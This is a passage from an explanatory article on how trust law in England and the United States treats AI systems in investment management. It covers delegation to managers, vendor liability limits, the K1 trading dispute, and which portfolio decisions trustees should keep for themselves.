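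Brown's distinction between operational and discretionary work is harder to defend. Asset management involves a lot of discretion, yet the 2000 Act lets trustees delegate it, as Brown notes. The Act reserves certain subjects to the trustees, such as distributions, but not every task that needs judgement. Brown's distinction resembles the old one between ministerial and discretionary acts, which the Act replaced. An investment firm can accept wide discretion over the widow's portfolio and use AI to exercise it. The Act requires the delegate to be a "person", but it does not limit that person to simple work.

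Brown gives a 1987 case as one example of the kind of decision that is beyond AI's current capabilities. An estate held almost all the shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay, and a beneficiary entitled to 46 eightieths of the estate's shares asked the trustees to transfer them to him. Because a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority one, he would have received more than 46 eightieths of the value, so the court had the shares sold on the open market instead. Brown cites no test to show that AI couldn't make such a decision, and valuers routinely adjust for control. More importantly, the case was about distribution, which section 11 reserves to the trustees, so they could not have delegated the decision to any fund manager, however skilled. An argument based on what software can't do also needs revising whenever software improves, unlike the argument from legal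 personality.

Brown also says that an AI system cannot give the "proper advice" that English trustees must normally obtain before they invest, because an adviser needs a license under financial services law. The conclusion is right, but the statutory definition offers a simpler reason. Brown's earlier article, *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*, quotes the definition, which requires advice from "a person" whom the trustee reasonably believes to be qualified by ability and practical experience. The definition does not mention a license, though other legislation may require one. A trustee who has consulted only an AI system must therefore still get advice from a qualified person, unless the trustee reasonably concludes that advice is unnecessary or inappropriate.

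### What it means to call the system a tool

A Canadian tribunal applied the tool approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a case described in Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was an agent, servant or representative. The tribunal found it remarkable to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for the chatbot, which was simply part of its website. The case was a small claim unrelated to investing, and the decision does not bind American or English courts, but it did reject a business's attempt to separate itself legally from its software.

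The tool approach describes a simple rebalancing program well. Trustees who tell a program to sell shares when they exceed 65% of the portfolio have made the decision in advance, and they can read the rule. When an AI agent chooses which securities to sell and when, the trustees have approved a process without knowing what the agent will decide. Saying they made each decision personally is mainly a way of assigning responsibility.

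Beneficiaries could use this gap to argue that trustees who left the system alone had neither delegated to anyone nor exercised any judgement. In England, trustees must consider the suitability of investments and the need for diversification when they use their power to invest, and perhaps nobody considered either before a particular trade. The trustees would probably reply that they considered both when they set the system's limits, and again at each review. That seems a reasonable answer if the limits are specific and the reviews are genuine, but a poor one if the trustees gave the system access to the whole portfolio with only a general instruction to perform well.

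The tool approach also has an odd result under section 15 of the *Trustee Act 2000*. Trustees who let a tool trade unattended have not delegated, so they need no written policy statement, even though fewer people are watching the money than if they had hired a human manager. They would still be unwise to go without one, because they would find it hard to prove what the system was supposed to do.

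### Proposals for AI trustees

Some scholars think that AI systems could hold fiduciary office. Brown summarizes and rejects three such proposals. Anselmo Reyes, in a 2024 handbook chapter, argued that AI could become an "acceptable trustee" of trusts that people deliberately create, including discretionary ones, and would be cheaper and more consistent than a human. He saw more difficulty with constructive trusts, which courts impose on people because of how they acquired property. These can depend on intent and moral judgement, but he thought that law reform could deal with this. In his proposal, human "protectors" would assist the AI trustee, and contractual remedies would cover programming errors.

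Brown replies that AI has no legal personality and that these arrangements would not relieve trustees of their duties. Another problem with the contractual remedy is that someone must hold the claim against the programmer, and a program that is not a legal person cannot. The settlor might have made the contract, but settlors often die decades before their trusts end. A protector with the power to sue and to correct the AI's decisions could fill the gap, but would be doing much of a trustee's job.

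Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) argues that AI may one day take on fiduciary obligations on company boards. It also warns that AI's reasoning is often opaque and that relying on it too much could create a "superdirector" who interferes with discussion among the human directors. Li would always keep a human in the loop, so her proposal is of limited help to anyone who wants a trust with no human trustee. Brown's concern about a "super-trustee" would apply equally to a pension board that gave an AI system a seat and to one that merely stopped questioning the system's recommendations.

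Aleksei Gudkov went furthest, in 2020, comparing AI to a "quasi-person" with whom human principals could choose to form fiduciary relationships, for instance by unilaterally assigning it fiduciary responsibility. Brown answers that fiduciary status requires both legal personality and a human moral conscience, and that even Gudkov recognizes the legal limits. Unilateral assignment is especially hard to accept in a trust, because the trustee would be assigning away duties owed to beneficiaries who had not agreed to it. It might be tolerable for someone who risks only their own money.

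The conscience argument is weaker than the one from legal personality. English law has long accepted companies as trustees, and Brown cites a 1980 decision that professional trustees, such as a bank's trust company, must meet a higher standard than ordinary people. A company has no conscience apart from those of the people who run it. Brown could fairly reply that those people are enough, since they can feel bound by a duty and a court can question them. But a trust company that uses AI heavily and has humans in charge would then offer the same protection. Under existing law, the company would be the trustee, and its capital and insurance would be available to pay claims. Making the AI system itself a legal person would add little, because a beneficiary gains nothing by winning a judgment against a legal person with no money.

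### Three ways to use the same system

The widow's trustees could license an AI system and run it themselves, or hire a regulated investment manager that runs it. The settlor could also have given control of the investments to someone else, known as a trust director, who uses the system. The beneficiaries' rights would differ across these three arrangements even if the software were identical.

| | Trustees run it | A regulated manager runs it | A trust director uses it |
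|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the investment decisions in law | The trustees | The manager, within the delegation terms | The director |
| Position of careful trustees | No protection for a delegate's acts; a court judges how carefully they used the system | Not liable for the manager's mistakes | Often protected when they follow the director's instructions |
| Who else might compensate the trust | The vendor, as far as its contract and the general law allow | The manager, if it failed to take reasonable care | The director, if the law and the trust document impose a duty |

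**Trustees run the system.** The trustees save a manager's fee but give up the main legal benefit of delegation. If the vendor has broken its contract, the trustees can sue and hold what they recover for the beneficiaries. The widow has no contract with the vendor, and English courts are cautious about awarding damages in negligence for purely financial loss. The stricter rules on defective products don't help either. Enyo Law explains that in England they cover death, injury and damage to private property, and apply to AI only where a manufacturer has built it into a physical product.

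**Having a regulated manager run the system** fits the delegation statutes best, because American pension law and the British *Pensions Act 1995* point trustees towards a manager with the right legal status. An American investment adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty. Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* takes these to mean that the adviser must understand, validate and monitor an AI system, and disclose conflicts such as a bias towards the firm's own products. In England, according to Enyo Law, a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or failing to test it, and possibly for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

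Tracz (2026), in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, argues that to exercise reasonable care, a trustee must know whether the agent uses AI and should address its use in the delegation terms and periodic reviews. This seems right, at least where AI materially affects the investments. A trustee can do this without reading code. Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, told Bloomberg in 2019 that his team could not judge the code and instead judged a fund's setup and its capacity for research (reported in Insurance Journal, *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame*, 2019). A family trustee could ask similar questions, such as who tests the system and who can stop it.

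However, a manager does not guarantee results. If its system keeps to the terms and the manager takes proper care, the trust bears any losses. The same is true of the other two arrangements, provided nobody has broken a duty.

**A trust director uses the system.** The trustee may then have very little responsibility. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, warns that in many jurisdictions the director is not a fiduciary and the trustee is not liable for following the director's instructions. He is particularly worried about states such as South Dakota and Delaware, which he says have relaxed their rules to attract trust business. Some trusts are also "silent", meaning the beneficiaries may not know the trust exists. A longer version of his argument, FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, combines these features in a case where the director of a silent trust lets an AI platform move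 assets without any human review of individual decisions, and flawed data leads to a loss. The platform is not a legal person, and the trust documents excuse everyone else.

Erskine describes what the law may permit and does not report a trust that has suffered such a loss. The result depends on several choices by the settlor and the settlor's lawyers, and a director who owes fiduciary duties can be as good a defendant as a manager. But Erskine has identified the arrangement in which the beneficiaries could have nobody to sue, even though the law treats AI as a tool, because the person responsible owes them no duties. A director who chose shares without AI could have the same protection, but AI makes it easier for one person to run a large portfolio without employing anyone who might object.

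A settlor might even name the AI system as the director. This would probably fail because nobody would hold the power, which is also why the system cannot be a delegate. A settlor who wants the trustees to use a particular system would do better to permit them to use it and leave them free to stop using it.

### What a vendor's contract can exclude

Suppose the trustees pay $20,000 a year for the system that went over the 65% cap, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the trustees prove their claim, the trust recovers at most $20,000 of the $400,000 loss. The trustees must pay the other $380,000 if they were in breach; otherwise, the widow and her children bear that loss.

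If the $20,000 limit covered reckless conduct by the vendor, it would be hard to reconcile with the official comment to section 9 on contracts that leave a trust without recourse, since recovering 5% of the loss is close to having no recourse. A limit that covered only ordinary carelessness might be acceptable. But the comment concerns delegation, and a software license is not delegation if the trustees run the system. The trustees would instead have to show that it was prudent to manage $10 million with a product sold on those terms. They might be able to show this if the system only drafts proposals for them to consider. If it can place orders by itself, they would need good independent controls, and preferably insurance. Brown recommends that trustees consider professional liability cover or an indemnity fund. Trustees should also check that any policy covers unattended trading.

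The test of reasonable necessity in section 14 of the *Trustee Act 2000* has the same limitation, because it does not apply to a contract with a vendor who is not a delegate. It does apply where the trustees hire a manager who uses AI, and AI makes all three kinds of restricted term more important:

- **Substitutes.** A manager may buy trading signals from an outside developer. If the manager weighs them and decides what to do, the developer is only a supplier. If the manager passes every signal straight to the broker, the developer has arguably become a substitute, and the trustees should have agreed to that.
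- **Limits on liability.** A clause that excludes "loss caused by model error" might be a minor exception in a contract with a traditional manager. In a mandate that an AI system runs, it could exclude most of what is likely to go wrong. Trustees would find it difficult to call such a clause reasonably necessary unless every suitable manager insisted on it.
- **Conflicts of interest.** A manager may want permission to use a system that can recommend the manager's own funds. The trustees need to know about this before they can decide whether to allow it.

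The manager's own contract with the software vendor may also set a low limit on the vendor's liability. The manager bears any resulting shortfall unless it has passed that risk on to the trust.

Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that a company that deploys an AI system owes fiduciary duties within the scope of what the system in practice undertook to do, and should not be able to disclaim them in boilerplate terms of service. He thinks courts can reach this result without new legislation, because they have always looked at the facts to decide whether a relationship is fiduciary. If they agreed, a vendor whose product offered to "manage your trust's portfolio" might owe duties much like a manager's, whatever the license said. This would remove much of the difference between buying software and hiring a firm. This is still a proposal, so trustees who sign a contract today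 should assume that its limits on liability will hold, subject to the ordinary rules against unfair terms.

Trustees can also try to limit their own liability. Brown notes that an English settlor may restrict the trustees' statutory duty of care in the trust document, but that pension law makes an exception for pension funds. If both the trust document and the vendor's contract exclude liability for carelessness, the beneficiaries of a family trust could lose the $400,000 even though somebody was plainly at fault.

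### The K1 case

The best-known dispute over an investment account run by AI never reached judgment. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) described it as the first case in which the English courts had considered who is liable when such a system causes substantial losses. The investor was VWM, a company owned by Samathur Li Kin-kan of Hong Kong. The manager was Tyndaris, whose chief executive, Raffaele Costa, had personally promoted the system, called K1. K1 searched news and social media for signs of investors' mood, predicted movements in American share futures, and sent orders to a broker.

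According to Insurance Journal, K1 managed $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was the investor's own cash and the rest borrowed. It began trading in late 2017. On February 14, 2018 it bought $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. American inflation figures came out higher than expected, the index fell, and the position reached its stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses. The stop-loss was only 1.4%, but the position was so large that the account lost $20.5 million, or about 8% of the investor's own cash. The index recovered within hours.

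Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. Much of the argument was about the stop-loss. The investor said he had been told that K1 would set a suitable level each day using its "deep-learning capability". Costa denied this and said he had told the investor that humans would set the level. Daniel Mattes, whose company 42.cx developed K1, told Bloomberg that the system was never designed to set stop-losses, and that it produced signals which Tyndaris had to decide whether and how to act on.

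The parties in effect disagreed about which decisions the system was making. Trustees can avoid this dispute by stating in the delegation terms who sets each limit, who may change it, and whether the system can influence it. They would also want the terms to specify who acts on the system's signals, since the developer and the manager described the division of work differently.

NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?* considered several parties that might be responsible, including Tyndaris, Costa, other Tyndaris staff and the software developer, all of them people or companies. The court was due to consider how K1 worked, what testing Tyndaris had done, and how much human intervention was appropriate, but Collyer Bristow reports that the parties settled in May 2020. In August 2025 the firm wrote that no UK court had yet ruled on those issues.

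Even a judgment would have left some questions open for trustees, because VWM was investing its owner's money and had its own contract with Tyndaris. If VWM had been a trustee, the beneficiaries would normally have depended on it to bring the claim against Tyndaris. They might also have sued VWM itself for relying on a sales presentation and simulated returns when it invested $250 million of their money.

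## Which investment functions can be automated?

To avoid a dispute like the one over K1, trustees need to divide the work function by function before a system starts. Managing the widow's $10 million involves about a dozen functions. A system that can safely move idle cash into a deposit fund unsupervised may be unsuited to deciding how much of the trust to hold in shares.

### Four tests

1. Can the trustees state the instruction in advance and check whether the system followed it? "Sell shares when they exceed 65% of the portfolio" passes. "Buy good companies" fails, because nobody could say for certain whether the system had complied.
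2. Can someone undo an error cheaply? Reversing an unwanted purchase of a large index fund costs little, but a vote at a company meeting is final.
3. Does the choice divide benefits between beneficiaries? If it does, the duty of impartiality applies, and a better forecast won't settle what is fair.
4. Does the decision need facts that the system lacks? Market data does not include the widow's health or her other income.

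The answers suggest one of three arrangements. Under "automate within limits", the system acts by itself, and hard limits block any order outside them. Under "automate with approval", the system prepares a complete action that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Under "prepare only", the system gathers material and sets out options, and a person decides.

A choice that divides benefits among beneficiaries usually belongs under "prepare only", unless a limit can remove the conflict. Trustees can often fix other problems by supplying a missing fact or having someone catch expensive mistakes before the system acts.

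| Function | Can trustees state and check the instruction? | Is an error cheap to undo? | Does it divide benefits? | Does it need facts the system lacks? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | Yes | Yes, before anyone trades | No | Not for market data | Automate within limits |
| Order execution | Yes | Usually, for small orders | No | No | Automate within limits |
| Rebalancing | Yes | Usually, apart from tax | Not if it restores the agreed mix | Planned withdrawals | Automate within limits |
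| Tax-loss selling | Yes | Usually | Slightly | Trades in other accounts | Automate within limits |
| Cash management | Yes | Yes, between the trust's own accounts | No | Planned payments | Automate within limits |
| Return forecasts | The method, but accuracy only years later | Yes, before anyone trades | Indirectly | Sometimes | Automate with approval |
| Security selection | Partly | Usually, for listed securities | It can | Sometimes | Automate with approval |
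| Share voting | For routine votes | No | Occasionally | In contested votes | Automate with approval |
| Reporting | For the figures | Usually | No | The reasons for decisions | Automate with approval |
| Portfolio construction | Only once the trustees have set the objective | At first | Yes | Yes | Prepare only |
| Valuation of illiquid assets | Partly | Often not | It can | Yes | Prepare only |
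| Choice of managers | Partly | No | Rarely | Yes | Prepare only |

These judgements suit a trust like the widow's, which holds widely traded shares and bonds. They do not follow Brown's distinction between operational and discretionary work. For example, timing a large order requires discretion but passes the tests.

### Trading, tax and cash

Order execution is the easiest trading function to automate, because someone has already decided what to trade. The software splits the $600,000 sale of shares into smaller orders, and the trustees can compare its prices with that day's market prices. The main danger is an order or position that is too large. K1's position was six times the investor's cash, so a small fall in prices caused a large loss. Hard limits on order size and borrowing would have helped more than better timing. Software needs to enforce these limits, because a person who reads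 the log an hour later is too late to stop the order. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021) argues that clients and senior managers cannot be comfortable with opaque trading systems unless the controls are automated too.

Rebalancing restores a mix that the trustees have already chosen, so it does not change the balance they struck between the widow and her children. If each trade costs 0.1%, selling $600,000 of shares and buying bonds costs $1,200, and reversing both trades costs another $1,200, apart from any change in prices. Tax can make a mistaken trade much more expensive. If the trust pays 20% tax on gains and the shares originally cost $400,000, the sale creates a $40,000 tax bill, and buying the shares back does not cancel it. Trustees of a taxable trust could let the system rebalance freely up to a yearly cap on gains and require approval above it.

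Tax-loss selling means selling a holding that has fallen in value and using the loss to offset taxable gains, usually while buying something similar. American tax law disallows the loss if the taxpayer buys a substantially identical security within 30 days before or after the sale. A system without access to the trust's account at another broker could easily trigger this rule. This usually only delays the tax benefit, because the disallowed loss is added to the replacement's cost for tax purposes. Tax-loss selling is therefore a reasonable candidate for automation, even though the system may lack some facts.

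A system could manage cash by holding two quarters of the widow's expected income, about $140,000, and investing the rest. Someone still has to tell it if she is about to move into a nursing home. Payments out of the trust need more care because money sent to a fraudster is seldom recovered. The Society of Pension Professionals (SPP), a British trade body, urges pension trustees to ask their providers about protection against cloned voices, deepfakes and fraudulent instructions, according to Pensions Age's *SPP launches AI governance framework for pension schemes*. Automatic payments should go only to an account that a person has verified.

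Data gathering moves no money, but the other functions depend on it. If a system misses a two-for-one share split, it may record that a holding has halved in value and buy more to restore the portfolio's target mix. Comparing holdings with the custodian's records before each trade would catch the error. Private documents need a separate limit. Addleshaw Goddard's *SPP paper on "Governance in the Age of AI"* (2026) reports the SPP's warning that sharing a document with a public AI tool puts it in the public domain for future searches. That warning is probably too broad, because providers differ in what they keep and reuse, but a trustee would still struggle to justify uploading the widow's medical letters.

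### Forecasts, securities and the asset mix

An error in a return forecast is easy to correct if someone notices it before the forecast is used. But such errors are hard to notice, because a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check and respectable methods disagree widely. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) report that standard methods gave return forecasts for large American companies' shares ranging from 4.0% to 12.5% a year. Their software's final forecast was 6.8%.

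For the widow's trust, a forecast return of 4% on shares would match the forecast for bonds. A program that weighed only return and volatility would then move nearly everything into bonds. That would raise the widow's income and leave her children with very little growth, even though nobody had decided to favor her. The trustees or their manager should therefore approve the forecasting methods and the resulting figures before the system uses them.

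Portfolio construction turns forecasts into a mix of assets. Computers do the arithmetic very well, but the result depends on the instruction. A program told to minimize volatility would put about 93% of the widow's trust in bonds, giving her an expected first-year income of about $387,000 but expected growth of only about $33,000. A program told to maximize expected return would buy only shares, with expected income of $200,000 and growth of $500,000. Both portfolios correctly follow their instructions. Choosing the instruction means deciding whether to favor the widow or her children, so the software should prepare options and the trustees should decide.

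Security selection can cause the same conflict on a smaller scale. Replacing $2 million of shares that pay 2% in dividends with shares that pay 4% raises the widow's income by $40,000 a year, yet the portfolio is still 60% shares. Trustees can limit such changes by setting a permitted range for the dividend yield. With that range and a list of permitted funds, a trust that uses only a few broad index funds could let the system select investments within those limits. Individual companies raise questions that are harder to put in a list, such as whether the settlor wanted to keep shares in a former family business.

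### Votes, valuations, managers and reports

Trustees can write rules for most routine shareholder votes, such as opposing any director who missed more than a quarter of the board's meetings. A system can apply these rules across hundreds of companies. A mistaken vote by one family trust will rarely change a result, but a large manager that repeats the mistake for thousands of clients might change several. A takeover bid needs individual thought, because a good price may benefit the children who will inherit the capital while the widow loses a reliable dividend. The system should send contested votes, along with its analysis, to a person.

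Illiquid assets, which owners cannot sell quickly, have no market price to check a valuation against. Suppose the trust also owned a building, and one child took it as part of an equal share after the widow's death. If software had valued it $300,000 too high, that child would receive $300,000 less than each of the others. A model trained on sales of similar buildings may have no data about a leaking roof or a tenant who is about to leave. The model can still prepare a range of values for a valuer to examine.

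Software can also compare managers' fees, past results and disciplinary records. But the delegation statutes protect trustees only if they themselves take care in choosing a manager. Past results are a weak guide to future ones, and judging whether a manager is candid about its mistakes takes conversation and references. Moving a portfolio to a new manager takes time and money.

Trustees can check the figures in a report to beneficiaries against the custodian's records, but they can check the explanation of a decision only against their own reasons. A language model asked why the trust sold some bonds may give a plausible reason that was not the trustees'. *AI in pensions* (Sibthorpe, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to the SPP's 2026 survey named inaccuracies and "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, as a significant risk. Someone who took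 part in the decision should approve the text before it goes out.

### Five levels of human control

Engineers have a more general way to describe how much of a task a person still does. In *A framework for understanding automation in terms of levels of human control*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2017) proposed five levels that classify a system by what its operator has to specify. Earlier scales classified systems by how much authority the machine had. In *A Framework for Analyzing and Discussing Level of Human Control Abstraction*, Johnson (2017) explained that this authority is a poor guide to how hard the person has to work.

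The levels are easiest to understand with a drone as an example. The table applies them to the $600,000 sale of shares and then to the functions above.

| Level | What a drone operator specifies | What a trustee specifies for the share sale | Functions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The position of each control surface and the motor power | Each order, with its size, price and time | Choice of managers, valuation of illiquid assets |
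| Augmented | The movement wanted; software adjusts for wind | "Sell $600,000 of shares today"; software splits and times the orders | Order execution, reporting |
| Parametric | Height, speed and direction | A 60% target and a 65% trigger | Data gathering, return forecasts, rebalancing, tax-loss selling, cash management, share voting |
| Goal-oriented | A destination; software plans the route | The income needed and a limit on volatility; software works out the mix | Security selection, proposals for portfolio construction |
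| Mission-capable | The whole mission, before takeoff | "Support the widow, then pass the capital to her children"; software works out the rest | None |

At the mission-capable level, people control only the mission, and the system chooses its own intermediate goals. In a trust, those goals would include how much income the widow should receive, a decision reserved for the trustees.

According to Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams*, people probably need to pay less attention as their instructions become less detailed. But a trustee who has specified only an income target may have little idea why the portfolio holds the assets it does.

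The levels measure how detailed an instruction is, not whether anyone approves the result. Portfolio construction is at the goal-oriented level in the table, but the software only proposes a portfolio. A rebalancing program is one level lower, but it makes trades without anyone approving them first. Trustees need to settle separately in the delegation terms how detailed the instructions will be and whether someone must approve the result.

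Ang and colleagues point out that an investor can give the same system more or less freedom by changing the limits in the investment policy. In the widow's trust, a tracking-error limit of 1% would keep shares between about 54% and 66% of the portfolio, and her expected income between about $267,000 and $293,000. A limit of 6%, the figure in their example policy, would allow shares to range from about 22% to 98%, and her expected income from $205,000 to $355,000. Under the looser limit, the trustees would leave most of the choice between her interests and her children's to the software.

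### How risk tiers set the amount of oversight

In July 2026 the SPP, a trade body, published a non-binding framework that sorts pension schemes' uses of AI into low, medium and high risk. The tiers depend on the consequences of a wrong output rather than the type of technology, according to CFI.co's *SPP AI Governance Framework* (2026). High-risk uses, which include those that directly affect members' benefits or advice, require enhanced governance and robust validation, according to Actuarial Post's *SPP launches AI Governance Framework for Pensions Industry*. The SPP also suggests keeping a register of each use's owner, approval process and review frequency.

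A family trust cannot copy these tiers exactly. If a pension scheme promises a fixed pension, a bad trade reduces the fund but does not immediately change what any member receives. In the widow's trust, a mistake in the asset mix could reduce her next payment, so her trustees should probably treat several investment functions as riskier than a large pension scheme would.

For human oversight, the SPP relies on draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Under the ICO's test, a reviewer must understand the system's logic and limitations and have the authority and information to reach a different conclusion. The reviewer must check every decision, not just a sample, while it can still be changed.

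If a system proposes 300 trades a year and each takes ten minutes to review properly, the reviewer needs 50 hours a year. A trustee who does not have 50 hours should cut the number of trades or tighten the limits, because approving trades faster would defeat the purpose of reviewing them. Jo Fellowes, who chairs the SPP's administration committee, told CFI.co that trustees had not yet challenged administrators and advisers enough to learn whether their practices would meet the ICO's criteria.

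The ICO's draft covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. An AI agent that starts a rebalancing makes no decision about a particular person, so CFI.co argues that it falls outside the test, even though the work it does required an accountable person until recently. CFI.co recommends that firms give each agent a clear mandate and a responsible owner, log its actions and the reasons for them, and make sure someone has the authority to shut it down. These are sensible minimum requirements for every function in the "automate within limits" group, where nobody reviews individual trades.

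### What the industry has automated

Surveys show that most financial firms use AI, but there is much less survey data on how many let it make investment decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey carried out with the FCA, found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. According to the technology news site The Stack, 55% of reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but only about 2% were fully autonomous. Most uses were in areas where an error would have a small impact.

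The law firm Linklaters notes that the 118 survey responses behind these figures came mostly from British banks, with only some from asset managers. The figures are also old for a field that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes as moving towards generative and increasingly autonomous systems. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still used the 75% figure while the regulators gathered new data. The regulators' 2026 survey includes questions about AI agents, and another law firm, Burges Salmon, expects results by the end of the year.

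In the SPP's surveys, 87% of responding pension firms said they used AI in 2025, and 100% did in 2026. The Pensions Regulator's *AI plan* cites the 2026 survey as suggesting universal use. But CFI.co learned that only 26 of the SPP's 88 corporate members had answered, so each response accounts for almost four percentage points. Firms that don't use AI may also be less likely to fill in a survey about it. Sixty-nine percent of respondents expected AI to feature in up to half of their services, which could mean anything from almost none of them to half.

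Pension funds' own examples of AI use are mostly clerical. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, PLSA (2025), the trade body for British pension schemes, mentioned taking minutes and summarizing documents, and called communication with members arguably the most compelling use. Of its respondents, 59% expected pension schemes to use AI significantly to customize investment strategies in 2035, and 75% expected them to use it significantly to detect and prevent fraud.

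Automated advice services for ordinary savers had already gone further. For more than a decade, American services have rebalanced portfolios and sold losing funds for tax purposes without asking anyone to approve each trade. Large investors have also long used voting platforms that fill in routine votes from a written policy. Much of this software follows fixed rules rather than using AI, which suggests that automation depends more on clear instructions and errors that do little harm than on an advanced model.

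### Research assistants, or the whole analysis?

Gong expects AI agents in the near term to work as supervised co-pilots, constrained execution modules and monitoring systems within processes that people run. On this view, an agent in portfolio management would mainly assist with research. It might read company filings, test an idea against past data or draft a proposal, while a person puts the analysis together.

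Ang and colleagues think that investors who add AI agents to an unchanged process will miss most of the benefit. They compare such investors to early factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity rose sharply only after manufacturers reorganized their factories. They argue that human attention is the scarce resource in investing, since an analyst can follow only 10 to 20 companies in depth and a committee usually sees one recommended portfolio built by one method. Their 44-agent system carries out the whole analysis, from forecasts to a recommended portfolio, while people write the investment policy and approve the result.

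The evidence for this is thin, as the paper largely acknowledges. It presents a single run from March 2026 and says that this is not evidence of outperformance. Past data cannot provide a clean test of the system, because the language models have already learned what markets did. The paper also warns that agents built on the same model may share its errors, so 21 apparently different ways of building a portfolio could amount to the same bet. Its three authors are co-founders of the New York firm Altbridge and may gain if investors adopt such systems.

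Both views leave the final approval to people, but they differ in how much those people would know about the analysis. A manager who uses agents as research assistants has worked through some of it and may notice an odd forecast, while a committee that receives a finished recommendation has to find the problem in a memo it did not write. A pension fund with its own investment staff could rerun the doubtful parts, but a retired teacher who is sole trustee probably could not, and would do better to hire a manager who can.

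The argument about scarce attention is also weaker for a small trust. A pension fund that chooses among 18 types of asset may well learn something from comparing 21 methods. The widow's trustees hold shares and bonds, and their hardest question is how much investment growth for her children to give up for her income. Running more methods would give them more mixes of shares and bonds to choose from, but they would still have to make that decision themselves.

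## Which decisions must trustees keep, and why?

A computer program can work out what dozens of mixes of shares and bonds would mean for the widow and her children. Choosing a mix is a reserved decision, which a delegate or an AI system may prepare but only the trustees may take. The delegation statutes expressly reserve a few functions but mostly leave trustees to infer whether they must set investment objectives themselves, so trustees who want a clear boundary have to write it. Palkowski recommends that trustees keep authority over "material decisions", such as changes to investment objectives or departures from the trust's terms. That is a reasonable start, but a system can identify material decisions only if the trustees list them.

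### The reserved decisions

| Reserved decision | What triggers it | What the trustees should record |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the objectives or risk tolerance | A change in a beneficiary's health, income, family or country of residence; a scheduled review; a proposal from the delegate | The old and new objectives, the facts behind the change and who checked them, and the expected effect on each beneficiary |
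| Changing the benchmark | New objectives; an index that no longer resembles the permitted assets | The reason, the date, and past results against both the old and the new benchmark |
| Admitting a new asset class, or borrowing | A proposal to buy something outside the permitted list, or to invest more money than the trust has | The power in the trust document, the largest plausible loss, how the trust would get out, and a cap on size |
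| Waiving a limit | The portfolio is outside a limit, or soon will be, and the delegate wants to leave it there | Which limit, by how much, why, and when the waiver ends |
| Departing from the trust's terms | A proposal that the trust document forbids or does not clearly allow | The legal advice, and the court order or other authority for going ahead |
| Distributing assets | A beneficiary's request, or a date or death that the trust document names | The power used, the amount, the beneficiary's circumstances and the reasons |

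Risk tolerance here means how large a loss the trustees will let the beneficiaries bear in exchange for a higher expected return. Borrowing is on the list because it can quickly increase the possible loss. If the widow's trust borrowed $5 million to buy more shares and their price fell by a fifth, it would lose an extra $1 million and still owe the $5 million.

A waiver needs an end date, because without one it in effect sets a new limit that the trustees never decided on. Trustees also need to be told about a breach before they can decide whether to waive the limit. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the SPP, the pensions trade body, advises trustees to define which AI-related incidents must be reported directly to them and which an administrator can handle.

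Trustees can waive a limit they wrote, but they usually have no power to waive one the settlor wrote. They may also misread what the settlor wrote. *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a family trust that the bank managed from 1922 to 1986. For decades the bank wrongly believed that the will let it buy shares only in companies like those the settlor had owned. Lord Justice Dillon called it "inexcusable" that the bank never took legal advice on the point. An AI system might have read the clause correctly, but if it had made the bank's mistake, it would have applied it to every trade. A lawyer should therefore confirm what the trust document permits before anyone turns it into instructions for a system.

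A system can send the widow the income she is already entitled to, because this involves no new decision about distribution. Paying out capital early, where the trust document allows it, does involve one. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the SPP also advises pension schemes to check any AI that influences members' benefits against Article 22 of the UK's data protection law, which restricts automated decisions about individuals.

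Trustees should also say what happens while a reserved decision is pending. The High Court's *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022) involved two environmental charities whose trustees wanted to avoid investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement. They had a draft policy by April 2020 but wanted the court's approval before using it, so their investment manager, Cazenove, kept following the 2015 policy for the next two years. An AI system needs the same instruction to follow the old policy until the trustees approve a new one, and not to treat their silence as approval.

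### Reviewing a delegate against its own yardstick

Trustees have to review what a delegate does, and they cannot do that if the delegate can change the standard it is judged against. Suppose the firm or system that manages the widow's trust holds only 30% in shares, in a year when shares rise by 20% and bonds stay flat. The portfolio gains 6% and the 60/40 benchmark gains 12%. If the delegate can switch the benchmark to 30/70, the shortfall disappears from the report. The delegate may have had a good reason to hold fewer shares, but the trustees would not see the shortfall that should prompt them to ask for that reason.

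This argument applies equally to people and software. It does not weaken as software improves, because even a system that forecasts very well is hard to review if it sets its own target.

However, the argument shows only that the delegate should not control the objective. The trustees could hire a separate consultant to set it and still have an independent standard for judging the delegate. Falling behind a benchmark is a reason for trustees to ask questions, but it does not prove that anyone failed in their duty. Miss Nestle, the settlor's granddaughter, tried to prove her loss by comparing the trust's shares with a share index, and the Court of Appeal rejected the comparison. Between 1974 and 1986, 12 growth funds beat that index and 21 did worse, and the judges would not assume that the managers of all 21 were incompetent.

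### More income or more growth

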